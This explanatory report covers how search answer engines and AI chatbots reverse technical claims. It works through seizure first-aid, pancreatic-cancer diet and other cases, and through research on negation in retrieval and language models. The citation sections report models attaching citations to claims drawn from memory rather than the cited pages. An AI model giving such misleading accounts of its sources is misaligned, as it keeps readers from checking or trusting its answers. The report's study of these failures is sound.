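# How answer engines spread reversed technical claims, and when their answers can be believed

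## How an answer engine turns web pages into an answer

An answer engine responds to a question with a written answer instead of a list of pages, and usually links to its sources. The term covers four kinds of product. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows above its search results. An AI Overview, at the top of the results page, is a summary that Google's language model writes from several pages. A chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, can look up pages during a conversation. A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations.

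An ordinary search engine ranks pages for a person to read. An answer engine also does much of the reading, so a person who sees only the answer cannot tell what the engine left out.

### Language models, training and retrieval

AI Overviews, chatbots and deep research agents all rely on a language model, a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes sentences and pages by adding a likely word, then repeating the calculation on the longer text. The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training. They feed the program an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, have it predict each next word, and adjust the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is poor. Further rounds of training favor answers that people or automatic checks have rated well. Google's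 *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the result as a technology that "learns patterns and structures from the data it is trained on".

A trained model therefore contains much information about the world, but its parameters do not list facts or record which page a fact came from. They also stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing published later.

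Retrieval gives the model information that its parameters lack. When a user asks a question, a search system finds pages that look relevant, and the answer engine puts passages from them in the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. This doesn't change the parameters, and the model has the passages only while it writes that answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google explains in its guide to generative AI features for website owners that its version relies on the company's core ranking systems to find up-to-date pages in the Search index.

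### One question in four systems

The same guide uses the sample question of how to fix a lawn full of weeds. A gardening page might recommend a weedkiller for use in spring and, two sentences later, warn against using it on grass sown within the past six months.

For a featured snippet, Google's automated systems pick a passage from the ordinary web listings, based on how well it answers the request, according to Google's help page. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* explains that a site's owner can opt out but has no other say in the choice. Clicking the snippet normally takes the reader straight to the passage on the original page. In the lawn case, the box might show the page's sentence about spring treatment. No model has rephrased that sentence, so its wording is as trustworthy as the page, but the box holds only a short extract and may leave out the warning even if it comes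 right before or after the sentence on the page.

An AI Overview draws on several pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customized version of Gemini that works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 Overviews and found a median of 8 references per Overview, ranging from 1 to 32. An Overview about the lawn would blend advice on herbicides, hand weeding and prevention into a few paragraphs that appear on none of the cited pages.

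Chatbots follow a similar pipeline, which *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes for search tools built on language models. A retrieval system fetches documents, and the software combines them with the user's question in a prompt. The model then writes a self-contained answer, with citations linking statements to sources. Chatbots differ in being conversational. They can reply from their parameters without searching, and earlier turns shape later searches. In Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of Search, a user who has asked a question comparing cats and dogs can follow up with "Which one lives longer?" and should still get an answer about cats and dogs. Google admits that the context may not fully carry across several follow-ups, so someone who mentioned new grass at the start of a conversation may get advice for old grass by the end.

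A deep research agent repeats the cycle many times, and what it finds in each round affects what it searches for next. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a design in which a lead agent analyzes the request and plans a strategy, several sub-agents search in parallel, and a separate agent handles the citations. One sub-agent might cover herbicides while another covers soil. This design allows far more reading than a single search, but the lead agent depends on what the sub-agents pass back, so the final report may be a summary of summaries.

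### What each step can lose

A question seldom reaches the index exactly as the person typed it. AI Overviews and AI Mode may use a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which the model writes several related searches and submits them together. For the lawn question, Google's examples are searches about herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. If the person had said that the lawn was new, none of these searches would include that detail, and the pages returned would mostly be about established lawns. Google also warns that AI Mode may respond differently when asked why an iguana is a good pet than when asked why it isn't, so a slanted question can determine which evidence turns up.

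An answer engine can retrieve only pages that are in its index and that publishers allow it to use. In June 2026 Google began to test a control, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that lets a site keep its pages out of AI answers while staying in ordinary results. The best page on a subject may therefore be missing from the AI answer but appear in the results just below it. Google also advises site owners to put important content in text, which suggests that the engine may miss a number shown only in a chart. Google uses the term "data voids" for unusual searches that have little good material to find, and it has tried to keep AI Overviews from appearing on them.

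The engine then selects a handful of passages from the pages, and a high rank is an imperfect guide to quality. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reported that their early research agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so a person who compares an Overview with the links below it is partly looking at different sources.

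When an answer engine condenses eight web pages into a few paragraphs, it has to leave out some of the content. "Use a weedkiller in spring" is shorter and reads better without the clause about new grass, but omitting that clause can turn helpful advice into advice that kills the lawn. A disagreement between two pages can also disappear when the model combines them into one smooth sentence. Google concedes that its systems may "misinterpret web content or miss context".

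Citations are meant to make up for these losses by letting a reader go back to the page. But one link may be the only citation for a sentence that joins facts from two pages, and the reader cannot see which of those facts the linked page supports. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models also identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", which leaves open whether a given page supplied the sentence or merely agrees with it.

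Google's results page cuts long Overviews short by default, so a reader who does not click "Show more" will miss any caveat in the hidden part. The crawler that Xu and colleagues built had to click it to capture the full text.

### Text from memory and text from pages

A model that writes from retrieved pages also draws on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short. Both sources feed the same calculation, and readers can't tell from the finished sentence which one determined its content. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues consider parametric knowledge a basic limitation of deep research systems because it makes it hard to ensure that an answer relies only on the documents supplied.

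A citation does not prove that a fact came from the cited page. The model generates a citation marker the same way it generates a word, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Factual sentences in these answers usually end with a marker, so the model is likely to add one even when the fact came from its training data.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the capital of Germany as an example. A model can answer "Berlin" without any document. If it then cites a page that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct because the page supports the sentence, even though the page played no part in the answer. If it cites a page about Berlin's night-life because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is wrong. The paper uses the term "citation faithfulness" only when the answer causally depends on the cited document. This is stricter than requiring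 the document to support the answer, and a reader cannot check it by opening the link.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. In their account, a model writes its answer first and only then picks a passage that resembles it closely enough to cite.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) isolates the cases where a model's memory conflicts with the retrieved pages. The researchers chose a value that a model might assert and changed it in every retrieved passage where it appeared. If the model still gave the original value, it must have drawn on memory, and no passage could support the claim. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of these claims carried a citation anyway. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, cited a source for 66 of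 70 claims from memory (94%) and 362 of 371 claims from the passages (98%). A reader could therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation. Claims from memory were not rare, since the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, made 56 of them and 224 from the passages. These models are small by current standards, and commercial answer engines may fall back on memory more or less often.

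Models can also replace correct prior knowledge with incorrect retrieved text. In ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues discuss, they did so more than 60% of the time. A false statement in an answer may therefore come from either the retrieved page or the model's prior knowledge, and the link beside it looks the same in both cases.

### How many people see these answers

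Google said AI Overviews had more than 1 billion users in March 2025 and more than 2 billion by July. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews in May 2026 and over 1 billion for AI Mode. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that the Gemini chatbot app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. These are all Google's own counts, and they don't measure how many people read an answer closely or act on it. People choose to open a chatbot, but Overviews appear with the search results. Google's help page confirms that users cannot turn them off, though a "Web" filter hides them after a search.

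How often an Overview appears depends heavily on the query. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, each from a fresh browser with no search history.

| Type of query | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Not in question form | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| In question form | 4,198 | 64.7% |
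| Beginning with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Beginning with "why" | 139 | 73.4% |
| Beginning with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Two words long | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 3,608 | 58.1% |

The overall rate of 13.7% is a poor guide to technical questions. The sample came from trending searches, so 51.4% of it was sports, and only 9.8% of sports queries produced an Overview. The rate was 39.9% for science, 26.6% for health and 18.5% for technology. People who want to know how something works or whether one thing causes another tend to type a full question, so the 64.7% rate for full questions is more relevant to them. Of the 47 queries that began with "does" or "can", 46 produced an Overview. That is a tiny sample, but a reversed answer does the most harm on yes-or-no questions like these.

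The 13.7% figure probably understates how often a search now ends in a generated answer. By July 2026, Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and it had said from the outset that AI Mode would generate answers for far more queries than Overviews did. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, and longer queries brought up Overviews far more often in the spring.

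## What makes a claim inverted

An inverted claim reverses the polarity, direction, order or condition of the claim it should convey. On a yes-no question, it puts "yes" where "no" belongs, or the other way round. The topic and the vocabulary can be entirely correct, since the whole error may come down to one missing word. Reversals take five forms:

| Form | Claim to convey | Inverted claim |
|---|---|---|
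| Dropped negation | This function is not safe to call from two threads at once. | This function is safe to call from two threads at once. |
| Reversed direction of effect | Salt lowers the freezing point of water. | Salt raises the freezing point of water. |
| Swapped roles or order | To dilute acid, pour the acid into the water. | To dilute acid, pour the water into the acid. |
| Flipped comparison | Copper conducts electricity better than aluminum. | Aluminum conducts electricity better than copper. |
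| Lost exception or condition | Binary search works on a list if the list is sorted. | Binary search works on a list. |

Unlike the other forms, a lost condition inverts a claim only for readers whose case the condition rules out. Binary search finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. If an answer omits the word "sorted", readers whose lists are sorted can still safely act on it, but on an unsorted list the search can miss an item that is there. Likewise, the weedkiller advice in the previous section, without its warning, is reversed only for new grass.

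One way to recognize an inverted claim is to reverse it and check whether the result matches the original claim. The reversal might add a missing "not", swap two names or change "more" to "less". If the claim has lost a condition, the test applies to the case that the condition covers.

### Neighboring errors

Suppose a manufacturer's page states that charging its battery packs above 45 °C shortens their life. An answer that charging above 45 °C lengthens their life would invert the claim. An answer engine could also make mistakes that don't reverse the claim. Fabrication adds something with no basis in the page, such as a rule that charging in the heat voids the warranty. A wrong detail replaces one value, date or name with another, such as 45 °C with 40 °C. Reversing the answer doesn't correct a wrong detail, because a reader who learns that 40 °C is wrong still doesn't know the right temperature.

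Omission and overgeneralization are closer to inversion, but they count as inversion only when the resulting claim contradicts the page. An answer that leaves out the temperature warning is incomplete but not false. An answer that leaves out only the words "except for the sealed model" attributes a weakness to that model that, according to the page, it doesn't have, so the answer is inverted for anyone who owns one. An answer that overgeneralizes by changing "its battery packs" to "batteries" extends the claim to other makers' batteries, which the page doesn't cover, so it goes beyond the page without contradicting it.

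Xu and colleagues used different categories when they compared claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages. They labeled a claim "Omitted" if no cited page addressed it, which is nearly the opposite of what omission usually means. For example, one Overview listed the ticket seller AXS as a source of Coachella tickets, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim may be fabricated or true. They labeled a claim "Incorrect" if a cited page directly contradicted it. This label applied to 2.7% of claims, but that isn't the rate of inversions, because a claim with a wrong date can also contradict a page. The label could also miss some inversions. If an Overview repeated the sentence about spring weedkiller and left out the warning, a checker could find that exact sentence on the page and pass it.

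### Reversing the source and reversing the facts

A source page can be wrong, so an answer can match it and still be the opposite of the truth. The table below shows the four combinations, using the claim about salt and freezing.

| | The source is right ("salt lowers the freezing point") | The source is wrong ("salt raises the freezing point") |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer agrees with the source** | "Lowers": true, and the source supports it. | "Raises": false, although the source supports it. |
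| **The answer reverses the source** | "Raises": false, and the source contradicts it. | "Lowers": true, although the source contradicts it. |

Both answers in the bottom row are inverted against the source, and both answers of "raises" are inverted against the facts. A reader who compares the answer with the linked source will catch a reversal of the source, but not a mistake that the answer repeats from it.

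An answer engine can easily give a true answer but cite a source that contradicts it. The model might take the correct fact from its training data and link to a mistaken page. A reader who follows the link would then have a reason to abandon the correct answer.

The table leaves out two complications. First, some questions have a third possible answer. If a supplement has no effect on memory, a page that claims an improvement is wrong, and so is an answer that reverses the page and claims a decline. Second, cited pages can disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues label these conflicts "Ambiguous", as when one page dates the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. If two cited pages disagree on a yes-no question, any definite answer agrees with one and reverses the other, so an answer can only be called reversed relative to a particular page.

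### Cases with a known source

In October 2021, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of Google's answer to a search about what to do after a seizure, alongside the hospital page the text came from. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* reproduces both. The featured snippet listed holding the person down, putting something in the person's mouth, giving CPR during the seizure, and offering food or water before the person was alert. The hospital had listed all four as things not to do. The Verge confirmed the result at the time, but it was gone from Google before PhoneArena wrote about it.

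This is a dropped negation, and the resulting advice contradicted the facts as well as the source. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, recommends easing a falling person to the ground, turning them gently onto one side and putting something soft under their head. The snippet also shows that copying text doesn't prevent inversion, since its words came from the hospital's page and only the "do not" was missing. The line about putting something in the person's mouth even kept the note that this could injure the teeth or jaw.

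A list can negate its items with formatting instead of words. Nozzle, a company that sells search-ranking software, described a snippet for the query "How to make the best risotto" that showed a numbered list from the food magazine Bon Appétit. The article was about the eight most common mistakes, and the magazine had crossed out each item, but the snippet showed them as steps.

A reversal can also come from a mismatch between the question and the passage. PhoneArena mentions a search for orthostatic hypertension (a sustained rise in blood pressure after standing up) that returned results for orthostatic hypotension (a fall). An accurate passage about the fall becomes inverted only if the reader takes it as an answer about the rise, which is likely when the two terms differ by a few letters.

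Not all bad first-aid answers are reversals. *Dr Google's advice on first aid*, an earlier evaluation of the answers that Google extracted for health emergencies, found that 18 of 27 gave directions that were either potentially harmful and contrary to guidelines or unsuitable for an untrained person. Its example of the first kind is home remedies for chest pain, and its example of the second is a tourniquet for bleeding. Neither has to involve a lost "not", because the source itself may have given bad advice.

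In the Artemis II case, an AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues described the crewed mission, which launched in April 2026, as orbiting the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit" and would loop around it instead. A spacecraft in orbit keeps circling the Moon, whereas one on a flyby passes it and moves on.

The Overview's claim is an inversion because the page explicitly rules out lunar orbit. Adding "does not" to the Overview's sentence gives the page's claim. The error could pass for loose wording, since looping around the Moon might count as orbiting it in casual speech. If the page had only used the word "flyby", the error would be closer to a wrong detail. The page was also right about the mission, so the Overview reversed the facts too.

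### A case with no known source

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that a Google AI Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect". Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* reports that she warned that patients who followed it might not stay well enough for treatment. Google replied that many of the newspaper's health examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that from what it could assess, the answers linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later turned off Overviews for some medical searches (Stuff, 2026).

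The published advice for patients supports the experts. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* lists no foods to avoid because of the cancer, but warns people who have lost weight against low-fat, fat-free and "diet" products. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Pancreatic cancer nutrition activity and improving the way you feel* recommends full-fat foods to patients who are managing smaller portions than usual. Dorothy House's *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from a hospice charity, answers the common question of whether to follow a low-fat diet with a capitalized "NO", and a summary that left out that word would miss the point of the passage.

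The Overview therefore inverted the facts, at least for patients who had lost weight. It is unknown whether it also inverted its source, because Search Engine Journal doesn't identify any page that the Overview cited, even in its account of the experts' objection and Google's reply. Repeating the search wouldn't settle this, because the newspaper found that the same query could produce different summaries from different sources at different times.

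The Overview may have reversed a sound page or accurately repeated a bad one. ActiveBeat's *Pancreatic cancer diet*, on a general health website, is an example of a bad page. It claims that doctors often recommend completely avoiding deep-fried or excessively fatty foods, because a diseased pancreas has trouble digesting fat. Nothing connects that page to Google's answer, but it shows how a plausible argument can lead to the wrong conclusion. Dorothy House also considers poor digestion but gives the opposite advice. Poor digestion makes patients lose weight, so they may need the calories in fatty food, along with a higher dose of the enzyme supplements that help them digest it.

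Google's defense is weak. If the pancreatic cancer answer did link to reputable medical pages, those pages probably gave the standard advice, which the Overview would have reversed. Recommending that readers consult an expert also doesn't change the advice that comes before it.

### When the source is out of date

A source can also become wrong after it is written. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, meaning that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in less than about 2^(cn) steps. For years computer scientists relied on it to argue that other problems were hard.

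In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. Because of the division by √log n, the exponent per variable keeps falling toward zero. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 0.38 at a thousand variables and about 0.27 at a million. For any positive constant c, however small, the algorithm is therefore faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow's post "The Exponential Time Refutation" appeared on the blog Computational Complexity on October 28, 2026.

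Suppose an answer engine now retrieves lecture notes from 2025 that describe the hypothesis as a safe assumption, and repeats that claim. The answer matches its source, but both are wrong. Neither a check against the cited page nor a reader who clicked the link would catch the error. The notes may have been reasonable when they were written.

The notes may contain two kinds of claim. One is "the hypothesis is true", which was already false in 2025, though nobody knew it, because a mathematical statement doesn't change from true to false. The other is "nobody has refuted the hypothesis", which was true in 2025 but is false now. Adding a date corrects only the second claim, since "as of 2025, nobody had refuted the hypothesis" stays true. If the notes included that date and the answer engine dropped this condition, its answer reverses the facts and misreports the notes.

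How wrong the answer is also depends on how much it claims. The new algorithm still takes an enormous amount of time on large problems, so an answer that nobody knows a fast method for every 3-SAT problem would still be correct after the refutation, even if it came from the same old notes.

Choosing recent pages reduces the risk, but a page can be newer than its content. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) went online on October 31, after the refutation, but it was recorded two days before the announcement and doesn't discuss it, as Aaronson pointed out in the post. A system that checked only the posting date would treat the conversation as up to date.

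A correct answer can also look inverted if its source changes before anyone checks it. Xu and colleagues often captured the weather pages behind an Overview hours or days after Google wrote it, when the forecasts had changed. Their checker marked the claims as contradicted or missing, although Google may have reported the right figures. A fair test for inversion requires the page as it was when the engine wrote the answer.

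### Why an inversion can be worse than no answer

Many errors don't affect what a reader does. A wrong release year for a hard drive won't change how anyone removes it from a server. But an answer that reverses whether the drive is hot-swappable (removable while the server is running) leads the reader to the wrong action.

Suppose 200 technicians each need to remove a drive from a running server, and half of them have hot-swappable drives. Shutting the server down first takes an hour. Pulling a drive that isn't hot-swappable while the server is running requires 50 hours of repairs. A technician who doesn't know which type they have, and considers both equally likely, would lose an average of 25 hours by pulling the drive without a shutdown, so they shut the server down. All 200 do this and lose 200 hours in total.

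Now the technicians consult an answer engine and do what it recommends. If it is always right, only the 100 whose drives require a shutdown lose an hour each. If it inverts 3% of its answers for both types of drive, three technicians with hot-swappable drives shut down needlessly and lose an hour each. Of the 100 whose drives require a shutdown, 97 shut down and lose an hour each, while three pull out a drive without shutting down and lose 150 hours between them. The total is 250 hours, which is worse than having no answer engine.

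| What the technicians have | Total hours lost |
|---|---|
| No answer | 200 |
| An answer engine that is always right | 100 |
| One that inverts 1% of its answers | 150 |
| One that inverts 2% of its answers | 200 |
| One that inverts 3% of its answers | 250 |

Under these assumptions, the engine stops being useful once it inverts 2% of its answers, even though 98% accuracy would sound excellent to most people. The break-even point depends on how much time a mistake wastes. If a mistake wasted only 5 hours, the engine could invert up to 20% of its answers before it did more harm than good.

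The extra 50 hours of loss also depend on technicians treating a "yes" as more reliable than it is. A technician who knew about the 3% error rate would work out that pulling the drive after a "yes" would lose an average of 1.5 hours to save one, and would shut the server down anyway. The group would then lose 200 hours, the same as with no answer.

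## Why retrieval and summarising reverse meanings

An answer engine can reverse a source's meaning at several stages. Software may separate a list from the heading that negates it. The search system may return a passage that covers the right subject but makes the wrong claim, and the language model may miss a "not" or drop a condition. Sometimes the question or the page is misleading to begin with. A better language model helps with only some of these problems.

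### A list without its heading

Writers often put a single negation above a whole list. A storage manual might have the heading "While the disks are rebuilding, never:" followed by "restart the server" and "remove a second disk". Without the heading, each item is an instruction to do the dangerous thing. Software that copies the list but leaves out the heading therefore reverses every item, as Google's seizure snippet did.

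The same cut can happen in an AI Overview or a chatbot, because the model receives passages instead of whole pages. Suppose a system splits pages into 200-word passages, and the manual's heading ends at word 200. The next passage then begins with "restart the server" and looks like a good match for a question about what to do during a rebuild.

A more capable model cannot restore a heading that isn't in its input. It might detect that a list of seizure advice conflicts with the many first-aid pages in its training data, but it probably has nothing to compare with the manual for one make of disk array. The engine can prevent the error by keeping headings attached to their lists, or a page's author can do so by putting "do not" in every item. The hospital behind the seizure snippet instead revised its page to contain no negation words at all, as Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme noted in *NevIR*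 (2023).

### Matching the topic and missing the "not"

A search system scores how well a passage matches a question. One simple score, cosine similarity, compares word counts. The system multiplies the two texts' counts for each word, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The score is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

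"Patients should avoid high-fat foods" and "patients should not avoid high-fat foods" share five words, counting "high-fat" as one. Each shared word contributes 1, so the sum is 5. The sentences have five and six words, so their vectors have lengths √5 and √6, and the cosine is 5/√30, or about 0.91. The two sentences give opposite advice but score as nearly identical. "People with this cancer must stay away from greasy meals" gives much the same advice as the first sentence but scores 0 against it because they share no words.

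The question "Should patients avoid high-fat foods?" has exactly the same five words as the first sentence, so it scores 1.00 against that sentence and 0.91 against the one with "not". For the pancreatic cancer patients in the previous section, the method would rank the wrong advice above the right advice, regardless of the medical facts. In a longer passage, a "not" changes the score even less. For a passage of n different words, the cosine between the versions with and without "not" is √(n/(n + 1)), which is about 0.996 for 113 words.

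Newer search systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from texts. Training adjusts the network until a question's numbers are close to those of the passages that answer it. Embeddings work for the greasy meals example because texts with similar content get similar numbers even if their words differ. They handle "not" much less well because training pushes apart texts with different content, and a statement and its negation have almost the same content, as Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues explained in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025).

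Their taxonomy also lists many forms of negation other than "not", including exceptions ("besides"), prefixes and suffixes ("un-", "-less"), and words with a negative meaning, such as "refuse", "lack" and "avoid". "Should not avoid" therefore contains two negations, and misreading either one reverses the advice.

### The NevIR test

Weller and colleagues built NevIR to measure how search systems handle negation. It has 2,556 pairs of passages, each passage about 113 words long, that differ only by a negation and the few words around it. In one pair, both passages describe how steel replaced nickel in coins, but one excludes the United States and Canada and the other includes them.

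For each passage, paid volunteers wrote a question that only that passage answers. For the nickel pair, one question is which countries replaced nickel, and the other is which did not. The volunteers were not allowed to use any word that occurred in only one of the two passages, because a system could then find the right passage by matching that word.

A system passes a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random ordering has a one-in-two chance on each question, so it passes 25% of pairs. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times, so it gets one question in each pair wrong and passes none. A score below 25% therefore suggests that the negation barely affects the ranking, not that the system systematically reverses the negation. Three people tried ten pairs each and got them all right.

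The 2023 results depended on how each system compared the question with the passage. Most embedding systems give each text a single list of numbers, which they can compute for billions of pages before anyone searches. None of these systems passed more than 12% of pairs. "Late interaction" systems keep a separate list for each piece of a word and find the closest match in the passage for each piece of the question. They did somewhat better. But in the examples the researchers inspected from one of them, ColBERT, a negation word in the passage was never the closest match for any piece of the question, so it added nothing to the score. Cross-encoders, which process the question and the passage together, did best, but they are slow, so in practice they only reorder a short list that a faster system has found.

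In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added newer systems, including language models prompted to sort a list of passages.

| How the system compares texts | Pairs passed, 2023 systems | Pairs passed, systems added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 2.0% | none added |
| Word weights from a neural network | 8.0–8.7% | 9.9% |
| One embedding per text | 6.8–11.1% | 6.8–39.0% |
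| One embedding per piece of a word | 13.0–19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder | 22.4–50.6% | 31.6–65.2% |
| Language model sorting a list | none tested | 11.4–77.3% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 77.3%. Some of the pairs that it and GPT-4o failed required more than spotting a negation. One depended on whether an invitation to an informal exhibition counts as an official event. Among systems with one embedding per text, GritLM-7B reached 39.0%, but OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6%, less than random ordering. Van den Elsen and colleagues point out that the best systems cost too much to run on more than the final short list, so the first search still depends on the weaker methods.

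Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Preference Is Not Position*. They first combined three search methods, including a recent embedding model, and the combined ranking passed 10.8% of NevIR pairs. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open language model, then graded the top 20 passages for each question from 0 to 4, and reordering them by grade raised the figure to 59.0%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the passages had to compete with a large pool of others and the final order also used the original search scores.

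In their combined ranking, both passages of the pair were in the top ten for 2,547 of 2,736 questions, so the search nearly always returned the right passage together with its opposite. A featured snippet shows only one passage, so the ranking determines which answer the reader sees. An engine that feeds ten passages to a language model relies on the model to choose between them. Qwen3-14B often failed to do so. For 571 questions, it gave both passages the top grade, which was reserved for passages that explicitly meet every condition in the question.

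NevIR is a harsh test, since most web searches don't turn up two pages that differ by one negation. Searches of technical documentation come close, though. The manuals for two versions of a program may differ only in whether a feature is supported, and a search for that feature will match both.

### Misreading a "not" while writing

Even with the right passage in its input, a model still has to process the negations correctly. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, using 1,950 texts, each paired with a copy in which an added "not" changed whether the text was accurate. For example, adding "not" to a true statement about the football club Bayern Munich made it false. Four small models had to judge whether each text contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that contradicts the facts or the source material.

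Accuracy usually fell when the text contained the added "not". Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on answers to questions and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue. The models tended to label negated statements as hallucinations. On the largest group of texts, the four models together correctly recognized 1,350 accurate texts without the added negation, but only 340 with it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their accuracy.

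These models judged text and did not write it, so the figures don't measure how often answers reverse a claim. The bias could still cause reversals if an answer engine used such a model to check its drafts. The checker would tend to reject "patients should not avoid high-fat foods" even when the source supported it. The four models that Seo and colleagues tested are also far smaller than those behind commercial answer engines.

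The weakness persists in more recent tests. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, although neither is its maker's newest flagship. Within one family of open models, Gemma 3, the version with 27 billion parameters repeated its answer in 37% of cases, compared with 61% for the version with 4 billion.

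The models repeated the original answer despite the "not" more often when they were more confident of it, even though knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to rule out. Measurements inside the open models suggest that the "not" weakens the signal for "Madrid" and strengthens the signal for a particular alternative, such as "Paris", but that the model still answers "Madrid" if that signal is strong enough. Retraining strengthened the effect of the "not" in the one model on which the researchers tried it.

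*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different fault in open models. Some parts of the models handled negation correctly, but others near the end of the calculation overrode them by promoting a simple shortcut. Switching off those later parts greatly improved accuracy. Both explanations could be right, and in either case the model registers the "not" but still produces the wrong answer.

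Accuracy can also depend on how a negation is worded. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models scored very differently on statements with the same meaning depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the separate word "not". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

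The 2026 tests show that current models can still mishandle a plain negation, but they don't show how often this happens when a model summarizes a page. The 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore not the chance that an answer engine will drop a "not". People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. The test also puts the negation in the question, whereas a summary has to carry it over from a source. In the Google AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, only 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page for any reason.

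### Summaries that lose their limits

A summary can keep every "not" and still mislead by leaving out who a finding applies to. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

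The researchers looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a result about the people in a study into a statement about a whole category, so that "parental warmth was protective in this sample" becomes "parental warmth is protective". It can change the past tense to the present. It can also turn a description into a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy". The researchers compared each summary with the original text but did not judge whether the original conclusion was sound.

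Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals, but the models differed widely. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The "accuracy" prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions with a simple prompt | Broad conclusions with the accuracy prompt |
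|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested that way except Claude broaden conclusions more. Nobody has established why. Newer models also tended to broaden conclusions more than older ones, though the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because people may rate confident, widely applicable answers above careful ones.

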